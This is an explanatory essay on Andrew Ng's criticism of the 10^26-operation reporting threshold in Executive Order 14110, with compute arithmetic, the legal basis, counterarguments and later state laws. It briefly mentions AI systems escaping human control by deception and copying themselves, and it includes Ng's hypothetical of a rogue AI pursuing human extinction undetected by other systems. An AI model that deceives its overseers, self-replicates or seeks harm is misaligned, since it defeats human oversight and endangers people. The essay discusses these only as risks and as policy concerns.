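# Andrew Ng's criticism of the compute reporting thresholds in Executive Order 14110

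## What the order required developers to report

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 required private companies to report to the US government on any AI model whose training took more than a set amount of computation.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain and the online course company Coursera, opposed the reporting requirement. He argued that computation is a poor measure of risk and that the reporting would eventually burden small companies and developers who give their models away. The strength of his argument depends largely on the wording of section 4.2, which required only narrow reporting but set few limits on how the threshold could later change.

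### The models in question

The reporting duty concerned "dual-use foundation models", which are defined in Section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which it learns to predict parts of the data from other parts without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

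The definition's examples of such tasks included making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and escaping human control by deception. A model with the underlying abilities met the definition even if its developer had tried to prevent users from using them by adding safeguards.

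Much of this depends on what a model can do, which is hard to know before it is trained. Yet section 4.2 also applied to companies that were only planning such a model. The drafters needed a measure that a company could calculate in advance, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the Time article *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called computing power a "crude proxy" for capability and said that experts did not yet know how to define the dangerous models directly.

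### What a company had to hand over

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports "on an ongoing basis". A company developing a dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to inform the government about:

- its current and planned work to train or produce such models, including the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process;
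- who owned and who possessed the model weights (the trained parameters, which are all that anyone needs to run a copy), and how the company protected them;
- how the model performed in red-team testing, meaning deliberate attempts to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The test results were supposed to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not yet written. Until it did so, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

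Companies had to report such tests if they had run them, but the order did not require them to run any or to adopt particular security measures. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)*, a paper on the use of compute in AI regulation, makes this point and adds that the reporting would still push companies towards testing, since a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. That seems right, so the duty probably demanded more of companies in practice than filling in forms.

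The order separately required companies, individuals and other organizations to report any very large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and computing power. Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

### The three interim thresholds

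Section 4.2(b) set the reporting thresholds. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (a floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a calculation on numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in a single data center and connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

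A cluster running at exactly the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for general models. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, and at 30 percent of it the same job takes about 39 days. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, cites a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time. At that speed a cluster would need some 50,000 H100s to reach the threshold. Nvidia's figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation, and without it the cluster would need roughly twice as many chips. Small firms did not own clusters of either size.

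The order's thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the "technical conditions" that would bring a model or cluster under the reporting duty. Biden instructed the Secretary to do this after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then to "update as needed on a regular basis". The order did not specify whether updates should make the threshold higher or lower. A Secretary could raise it as computing became cheaper, so that only a few giant companies had to report, leave it unchanged as more developers reached it, or lower it. A Secretary could also have added conditions other than compute. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. The October 2023 thresholds did not cover small developers, so Ng's forecast about them was a forecast about how officials would use this power.

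*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes (2025)* points out that the order also did not specify whether, or how far, the operations used in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose, counted towards the threshold. By contrast, the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act covers the cumulative computation used in training, and the Act's recitals include fine-tuning in that total. The omission could have mattered to a small company that adapted someone else's very large model. The company might use very little compute itself but still, on a literal reading, end up with a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations.

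### How much computation 10^26 is

Researchers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads text. The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. *Inverse Scaling (2023)*, a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, credits the formula to Kaplan and colleagues, who published it in 2020.

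For a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12), the sum is:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

That is about 17 trillion tokens. A smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, would cross the reporting threshold only after training on about 240 trillion tokens.

The formula is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon (2026)*, which estimates the carbon emissions of AI training, puts the true multiplier typically between 5 and 8. Using that range, the trillion-parameter model would cross the threshold at between 12.5 trillion and 20 trillion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so only those active parameters count in the formula. The developers of *Thomson (2026)*, a family of such models, used the formula this way to cross-check the compute figures they prepared under the EU's AI Act. Their main method multiplied the number of chips by the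 running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. A developer knows all of these quantities, so working out whether a model exceeded 10^26 operations was not the difficult part of complying.

When Biden signed the order, no model was thought to exceed the general threshold. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reported this in its newsletter that November, and Henshall wrote the same. The table compares some well-known models of the period with the threshold. The figure for GPT-3 comes from Morrison Foerster. The others are outside estimates from *Data-Centric AI Governance (2024)*, a paper critical of rules that focus on models.

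| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | closed | 3.14 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | open | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic, 2023) | closed | 3.9 × 10^24 | 4% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | closed | 2.2 × 10^25 | 22% |

Falcon-180B was among the largest open-weight models of its day, which anyone can download, run and modify. Its developers would have had to report it only if they had used about 26 times as much computation to train it. GPT-4 would have needed four or five times as much, and the administration meant for later models to reach the threshold. Scharre, who attended a White House briefing on the order, told Henshall that an official had said the threshold would miss current models but would probably catch the next generation of leading ones. Henshall also cited an estimate from Epoch, a research organization,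 that the compute used in training had been doubling every six months. At that pace, it would grow fivefold in a little over a year.

The threshold for biological models was much lower, at 10^23 operations. GPT-3, already three years old, had used three times that much computation. Morrison Foerster noticed that section 4.2(b) referred to "any model" above the thresholds, while the required disclosures concerned only dual-use foundation models, and suggested that the drafters probably assumed every model above a threshold was one. That assumption can fail for biological models because the threshold is so low. A model with 7 billion parameters passes it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, but the definition of a dual-use foundation model called for "tens of billions" of parameters. The order did not settle whether the developer of such a model would have had to report.

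### Why the order rested on a law from 1950

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an executive order has the force of law only where the Constitution gives the president the power in question or Congress has delegated it. To bind private companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War in 1950 to let the president direct private industry for the national defense.

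The Act now has three working parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and other financial incentives to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The order did not name the section it relied on. The Institute for Law & AI concluded in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that it was mainly section 705, based on the order's language and later statements by the Commerce Department. The department confirmed this by quoting the section in the rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein likewise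 writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Biden used the Act's power to gather information but not its power to compel production.

Even so, this was an unusual use of section 705. The Commerce Department had mostly used it for one-time surveys of a single defense-related industry, and according to LawAI its last survey of the AI sector dated from 1994. Reports with no end date were new. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that using the Act to force disclosure was "very aggressive" and open to challenge in court, but he doubted that the companies would sue, since most already cooperated with the government on AI safety. LawAI considered the public arguments against the order's legality weak but granted that using the Act this way in peacetime raised real questions of executive overreach.

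### Reports, and no license

Under Section 4.2, a company could train and release a model above 10^26 operations without a license or other approval, and no test result automatically stopped a release. This was partly because the section relied on a statutory power to collect information, which is a poor foundation for a licensing system. LawAI judged that a robust licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

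People who followed the order closely disagreed about what officials would do with an alarming report. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, said on television that companies would have to disclose their safety precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough", which sounds like more than record-keeping. Helen Toner of CSET told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would follow if a model failed its safety tests. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block such a model's deployment or even order its deletion. Blanchard thought that using the Act in that way would be "a stretch". So although the written duty was light, a developer in late 2023 could not be sure it would stay that way.

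### The separate study of open-weight models

Section 4.2 did not exempt open-weight models. A developer that trained one with more than 10^26 operations would have had to report the same information as any other developer above that threshold, including who possessed the weights, which would be hard to determine once anyone could download them.

Biden addressed open-weight models more broadly in section 4.6, which imposed no duty on developers. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and report to him. The department published its report in July 2024. Biden acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation" from such models as well as "substantial security risks", such as the removal of a model's safeguards. He also asked for "policy and regulatory recommendations", so when Ng made his case the government had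 not yet decided whether open-weight models needed their own rules.

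## Ng's case against the threshold

Ng taught at Stanford University and had earlier been chief scientist of the AI group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023). He also founded DeepLearning.AI, which sells AI courses, and was managing general partner of AI Fund, which invests in start-ups. He expected the reporting requirement to burden companies of this kind.

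### Four texts, October to December 2023

Ng (2023) responded to the order on X on October 31, the day after Biden signed it. He began by agreeing that the country needs laws to make AI applications "safe, fair, and transparent". His first complaint was about the order's use of the Defense Production Act, which he associated with war and national emergencies. He thought using it "distorts AI through the lens of security". Data Science Central's *We are seeing a bunch of AI regulatory announcements*, which lists the post's main points, includes a comparison of AI with electricity and encryption, which also have civilian and military uses. Ng thought it was a mistake to treat the safety of civilian and military AI products as a single problem.

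Ng then argued that small companies without big tech's compliance staff would eventually reach the threshold, because "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Reactions to the Executive Order*, 2023). He added that governments' reporting requirements "tend to become more burdensome" over time. He wrote that the order "isn't currently stifling startups and open source" but seemed to be a step in that direction, and that much would depend on how officials carried it out. He did not argue in the post that compute is a poor guide to danger.

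Ng's newsletter, The Batch, published weekly by DeepLearning.AI, covered the order on November 1 in *White House Moves to Regulate AI*. In an unsigned comment headed "We're thinking", the editors wrote that the order "has much good in it" but that "foundation models are the wrong focus". They preferred rules for applications with known risks, such as underwriting tools, healthcare devices and autonomous vehicles. The comment does not mention compute, and its objection would apply to any reporting duty on foundation model developers, however the government selected them. Elsewhere in the article, the editors described the thresholds as preliminary values that the government would update regularly. They also wrote that the order required companies to test certain models, which overstates what section 4.2 requires.

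In mid-November Ng published a letter to the newsletter's readers, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023). In it he accused the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation, of imposing "onerous reporting requirements" on developers of foundation models, including organizations that planned to release their work openly. France and Germany had just objected to those provisions, and Ng sided with them. People sometimes read the letter as part of his case against Biden's order, which it does not name. On the United States, he described a faction that was willing to slow the spread of open-source AI to keep it from the country's adversaries. He shared some of its worry about unjust wars but did not think this justified slowing open-source AI.

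Ng addressed the order again in writing on December 6, when he took part in the eighth of the AI Insight Forums that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted with three other senators. Ng reported in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* that the forum's subject was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The participants listed in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two academics prominent in warning about such scenarios, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) objected to regulatory proposals that use the amount of computation behind a model to determine its risk, "including a recent White House executive order", and called this "a flawed approach".

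Ng did not repeat the forecast about pocket watches in his December statement, so he never set out his whole case in one place. He made the prediction about small companies in October and criticized compute as a measure in December.

### Compute as a measure of risk

In the Senate statement, Ng compared AI models with electric motors. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor, suited to an electric car, can do more damage than a 2-horsepower motor, suited to a powerful blender. But someone could use either to make a dangerous medical device, run machinery in a bioweapons lab or power an armed drone, so he thought it made sense to regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors. Likewise, he wrote, people can use a small model or a large one to give bad medical advice, generate disinformation or control weapons.

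Since Ng conceded that size makes some difference, his argument has to be that use matters much more. If he is right, a compute threshold covers large models that nobody uses for anything dangerous and misses small models that are put to dangerous uses. Mowshowitz also quotes an example of the second problem from Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher who praised Ng's post. Someone could download an object detector, train a classifier to recognize ethnicity and mount a gun on a robot dog, and the whole system would have fewer than 100 million parameters. That is less than a hundredth of the minimum size in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

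Ng's motor analogy is weaker for the dangers that concerned the order's drafters. None of his examples of what a small model can do requires much capability, and a weak model probably gives bad medical advice more often than a strong one. The drafters were concerned about abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, which a small model may not have. If so, a model's size affects the danger, whereas someone building a bioweapons lab can use a motor of almost any size.

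Ng answered that people greatly exaggerate such dangers. On biological weapons, he pointed out that ChatGPT gives sensible advice on how to win an Olympic medal (find a good coach, train hard), but winning one remains very difficult. An attacker with an AI model would still have to do the lab work and spread the agent, which most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree was hard. He also expected a warning, because well-funded pharmaceutical companies would be producing cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could design a dangerous organism. On software flaws, he argued that tools for finding them favor the defender, who can then fix the flaws, though he made an exception for unequal contests such as a hostile state attacking a regional bank.

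On human extinction he offered a rough calculation, covering the next hundred years:

- one of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000;
- other leading AI systems fail to spot it and help stop it: less than 1 in 100;
- the rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying the three gives:

10^-3 × 10^-2 × 10^-2 = 10^-7

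That is one chance in ten million per century. The numbers are Ng's own guesses. He called the example hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and he wanted experts to do the exercise properly. The method also requires the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and the second figure looks too low for that. If the leading systems share training methods, a fault that turns one against people may well be present in the others, which would make them less likely to raise the alarm.

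The case against compute as a measure therefore depends a good deal on these estimates. People who accept them have little reason to want reports on models themselves, whatever the threshold. But anyone who thinks an AI-assisted biological attack is fairly likely will want a way to identify models that could assist one, and the motor analogy gives no reason to think compute is a bad way to do that.

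### Cheaper computing and heavier duties

Ng's X post predicts that the reports will grow longer and that cheaper computing will bring more companies over the threshold. Small developers will suffer only if both happen. If computing becomes cheaper but the reports stay short, many small companies will just have to send the government a little paperwork. Longer reports alone would burden only the giant companies that reach the threshold, and they can afford the extra work.

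Ng gave no figures for the fall in the cost of computing. Michael Borella (2023), in *Early Responses to Proposed AI Regulation*, put the price of an Nvidia H100 server at about $400,000 and estimated that the computing power available per dollar grows tenfold every few years. Each server holds eight chips, so the roughly 50,000 H100s needed to reach the order's threshold for clusters would have cost about $2.5 billion. The same computing power would cost $250 million after one tenfold improvement and $25 million after two, which is within reach of a well-funded start-up. A company that rents its computers would need even less money. If the threshold had stayed the same, smaller companies would very likely have reached it, as Ng argued, even if the improvement took much longer than Borella assumed.

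But the order let the Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold, which Ng did not discuss in the post. His prediction is convincing only if there is reason to expect that officials would not have raised it enough. One plausible reason is that officials would be blamed for raising the threshold if an unreported model later caused harm, but nobody would notice if they left it alone. Small companies and volunteer projects are also less able than large companies to lobby for relief in Washington. Ng did expect lobbyists to help shape the details.

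Ng said that reporting requirements tend to become heavier, but did not elaborate. Others made the same argument about the order that week. Nabeel Qureshi, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that regulations usually start out reasonable but work as "a one-way ratchet", and cited institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects. This single example does not establish how often or how fast reporting duties grow, but it makes the worry reasonable for a rule that officials could change on their own.

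### Applications and technology

Ng wanted governments to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. In the Senate statement, he distinguished the two by who can use the system. While engineers test and experiment with a trained model in a company's data center, it is technology, "essentially a piece of math" with many possible uses. It becomes part of an application when engineers use it to build software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. *Keep Open Source Free!* gives two more examples of applications, a website that offers a chat service and a medical device that interacts with patients.

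The best argument for the principle is that regulators can only write a sensible rule if they know what outcomes they want. A medical device should improve health and make no false claims, loan-underwriting software should not discriminate, and a self-driving car should not crash. Officials can weigh the benefits of these products against the harms and check whether each one meets the standard. They can't list the good and bad outcomes of an electric motor in the same way, because it goes into blenders and cars alike, and Ng argued that the same is true of a foundation model. Any rule for the model also burdens every product built on it, including the harmless ones.

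The distinction between a model and an application is clear for a diagnostic tool but much less so for a general chatbot. A chat service is an application by Ng's definition, but people can ask it for legal advice, computer code or instructions for a chemistry experiment. A regulator who tries to list the outcomes it wants from such a service faces nearly the same problem as one who tries to regulate the underlying model. In his reply to the post, Mowshowitz also argued that once anyone can download an open-weight model, a government has no practical way to police what people do with it.

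Section 4.2 also dealt with the security of models in training, a stage that Ng's principle does not cover. Thieves could copy a model's weights before the company releases it. Ng did not explain in the statement how a rule for applications would deal with a stolen model.

### Who gains from reporting duties

Ng also believed that large companies stood to gain from the fear of AI, and he had said so before Biden signed the order. On October 25, in *Feel the Fear* (2023), he warned that sensationalist claims about human extinction would cause serious harm. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) reported his view that the companies hoped to trigger strict regulation and dominate the market. He told the senators that companies that would rather not compete with open-source software had an interest in "hyping up fear". Frightened lawmakers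 might require licenses or burdensome reports, which would "pull up the ladder" and keep new competitors out. He also attributed financial motives to some nonprofits and public speakers, but acknowledged that some people who promoted these fears were sincere.

This argument makes one claim about how reporting duties affect competition and another about what large companies intend. The first is easier to defend, because compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's size. Suppose that preparing the reports takes one specialist who costs $200,000 a year. That is 0.02 percent of the budget for a company spending $1 billion on training, but 10 percent for a start-up with $2 million, and a volunteer project that gives its model away may have no money for a specialist. Smaller developers would face this disadvantage even if no one at a large company had wanted the rule. Borella reports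 a similar complaint in an open letter that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others sent to Biden that November.

Ng supported the claim about motives only by pointing to incentives. He named no company in the statement and described no lobbying for the 10^26 threshold. Incentives are weak evidence on their own, and Ng had incentives too, since AI Fund invests in start-ups. His November letter also makes it harder to attribute the order to talk of extinction. He wrote that few of the senior American officials he spoke to considered extinction a realistic risk, and that the topic tended to produce "eye-rolls". National security, the motive he had complained about in October, seems a better explanation of why the government wanted the reports.

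The threshold was also poorly suited to holding back smaller rivals in 2023, because even the largest companies had yet to reach it. It would have given large companies an advantage only if computing had become cheaper and the duties heavier, as Ng predicted.

### What Ng proposed instead

Ng wanted duties to increase with an application's risk and the number of people who use it. He took the idea from workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration places stricter requirements on large employers than on small ones, which protects most workers without overwhelming small businesses. Similarly, a company whose chatbot has 100 million users would have to disclose more than a research project with 100 test users. A start-up would take on heavier duties as it grew and could better afford them. Risk also mattered, since a medical device can kill a patient even if few people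 use it.

Reach is a good measure for harms that depend on an audience, such as disinformation, Ng's own example, but a poor one for harms that a single user can cause. A model with 100 users could help one of them make a weapon. A regulator also would not know how many users a product had until after its release, whereas a developer can calculate training compute beforehand. Counting the users of an open-weight model is harder still, because people run copies on their own machines. Ng's scheme would presumably place the duties on the companies that build products with such a model rather than on its developer, which fits his wish to protect open-source work.

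He also asked Congress to require more transparency from the largest platforms. The public had learned about the harms of social media from whistleblowers, journalists and luck, he wrote, and for years even YouTube's employees were not broadly aware that its recommendation system was amplifying hateful content. He expected similar problems with AI products, such as simulated boyfriends and girlfriends that might manipulate lonely people for profit. A bill called PATA would have opened social media companies' data to outside researchers. Ng called it a good step and wanted to extend it to any company that delivers content to a large audience, so that government agencies, academics and journalists could get the information they needed. So he did not object to reporting requirements for companies with many users.

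Finally, Ng wanted more money for agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy so that they could compete for expensive AI engineers. He wanted Congress to instruct them to write out realistic scenarios for each suspected danger, estimate the probability of every step and discard the unrealistic worries. This would have properly tested his own rough estimates. However, an agency studying biological weapons would also need to know how the most capable models performed when their developers tested them for that danger. Section 4.2 required companies to report those results, but Ng's transparency rules, which he designed for platforms with large audiences, might not have required this.

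## The case for the threshold and the evidence since

A compute threshold appeals to regulators mainly because a company can apply it months before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They added that a developer can't easily cut compute without getting a worse model, and that outsiders, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can check how much was used.

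A high threshold also applies to only a few rich developers, and any company that can pay for 10^26 operations can afford to report them to the Commerce Department. Defenders of the order could therefore concede that compute is a poor measure of risk and still think the rule worthwhile, because the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake only had to file some paperwork.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

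Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute generally makes a model better at predicting its data, which tends to bring wider abilities, and that these give people more ways to do harm. Each of these links is loose, so they wanted compute to serve only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would prompt a notification and then tests, and the results would help determine what the developer had to do. They also advised regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

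Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, replied that same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed number to work. Small recent models were outperforming much larger old ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion. Developers were also improving finished models with better data, further tuning and extra computation while the model answers a question, and a count of training operations captures little of this. Hooker suggested thresholds that change as the field develops, alongside an index of several risk measures.

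The two sides were closer than the titles suggest, since nobody claimed that compute alone could settle whether a model was dangerous. They disagreed about how many dangerous models the threshold would miss. Missing a dangerous model matters much more than including a harmless one, because the government gets no report on the model it misses.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant.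 So companies were training some of the world's most capable models below a threshold that the Biden administration had expected the next generation of leading models to cross.

This supports Ng's claim that compute is a poor proxy, but for a different reason from the one in his motor analogy. Ng had argued that people can do harm with a weak model. Anthropic's figures show that a strong model may not need 10^26 operations. That is a bigger problem for the threshold, because the drafters wanted to know about strong models.

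Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same LessWrong discussion that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the order would still have put Anthropic in contact with the government, and officials could have asked about its other work. A threshold can therefore be fairly good at finding the companies that matter while missing many of their models. Nesov also guessed that training improvements in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute. By that estimate, a model that originally needed 3 × 10^26 operations could be matched with 10^26, and another improvement of the same size would bring the compute needed well below the threshold.

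Kaplan was writing about pretraining loss rather than compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on it. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in training methods. But it leaves out whatever the model learns in reinforcement learning, and before training a company can only forecast it, so compute is still easier to put in a law.

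The same disclosure weakens Ng's forecast that the threshold would cover a growing number of developers. He assumed that small companies would eventually train models as large as those the biggest companies were training in 2023. If a leading company can improve on the best existing models with fewer than 10^26 operations, a start-up that wants a good model has less reason to use more than that.

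Earlier projections had supported Ng's criticism. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. These projections start from estimates of how much compute existing models used, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. The true counts will probably be lower, though cheaper computing could still push them up. Fewer companies than models would be covered, since one large company can train a dozen models.

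### What it costs to reach the threshold

Whether small developers would be caught depends on the price of 10^26 operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the real peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

That covers only the final training run. Staff, data, experiments and failed attempts come on top.

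Say a small company could manage $10 million. The price would have to fall by a factor of 13.9. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI hardware per dollar was improving by about 30 percent a year, and at that rate:

years = ln(13.9) ÷ ln(1.3) ≈ 10

Borella's looser estimate of a tenfold improvement every few years would shorten the wait to about four and a half years, if "a few" means four. Training with less precise numbers also lowers the cost of reaching the threshold, since the order counted an operation on an 8-bit number the same as one on a 16-bit number. Nesov puts the usual gain in speed at about two times on older chips and 4.4 times on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. A doubling alone would cut the cost to $69 million and the ten-year wait to a little over seven years.

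So if nobody had raised the threshold, the compute needed to reach it would probably have become commonplace in the 2030s. That is soon enough to make Ng's objection fair against a permanent rule, but the objection is weak against interim thresholds that officials could raise.

Some of the best open-weight models of 2024 and 2025 were also well below the threshold. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training it with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 percent of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released that December, activates 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025, took roughly 3 × 10^24. Both Chinese models used about 3 percent of the compute that would have required a report. It is unclear whether any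 open-weight model released in 2026 has exceeded the threshold.

Ng's two complaints conflict here. A regulator who accepted that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses important models might lower it to 10^25. But on the assumptions above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. Lowering the threshold would therefore impose the burden Ng predicted for small companies sooner.

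California eased this trade-off with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, legislators added a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". They then raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to a later analysis.

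According to the National Law Review, the final law requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments. Every developer above the compute threshold, including small companies, must publish a transparency report and notify the state of safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner in urgent cases.

This resembles Ng's proposal that duties should grow with a company's reach. But revenue is an imperfect measure of reach and an even less reliable measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue yet would escape the heavier duties, however capable its model was. The legislators seem to have known that the law left gaps. They included a finding, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional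 legislation may be needed at that time".

### How the duties changed

The Commerce Department began collecting information under the order in early 2024 with a pilot survey of developers. It did not publish the answers, so outsiders can't judge how much work the companies did to respond or whether officials learned anything useful.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to notify it every quarter if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The department would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting such an activity, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters.

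The department expected the reporting requirements to cover no more than about 15 companies, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. At $100 an hour, each company would spend about $33,000, or roughly 0.02 percent of the price of a single training run at the threshold. Official estimates of paperwork are often too low, but even ten times this cost would be small for a company that had trained such a model.

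The proposal is also the only time officials used their power to rewrite the order's technical conditions, and they did not move in the direction Ng feared. They left the model threshold at 10^26. For clusters, they raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and excluded from the computing-speed measure a shortcut that inflates a chip's advertised speed, so fewer clusters would have qualified. But the proposal also turned a vague duty to report "on an ongoing basis" into quarterly reporting with follow-up questions. The department never finished the rule, because Trump revoked the order first.

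The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objected that the proposal was poorly suited to open-source projects. Quarterly questions suit a company with a compliance office that knows what everyone is working on, but an open project may have contributors at several universities and firms, none of whom can answer for the others. Very few such projects could have afforded a training run of 10^26 operations in 2024, so the department could have accommodated them easily, for instance by letting one organization report once for the whole project.

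A heavier duty did follow in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls, used the same 10^26 threshold to identify what Kumar and Manning call "controlled models". Companies would need a license to send the weights of these models to many countries. Within fifteen months, the government had extended a reporting threshold to licensing. This is good evidence for Ng's general suspicion, but the framework exempted open-weight models, which he most wanted to protect. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May, before companies had to comply.

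States then took up the threshold. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois to the states with frontier AI laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often set a high training threshold. None of the three states is known to have lowered the number to reach smaller developers. California's legislators also struck out a power that would have let the attorney general adjust the law's definitions by regulation, which is how Ng expected the federal duty to spread.

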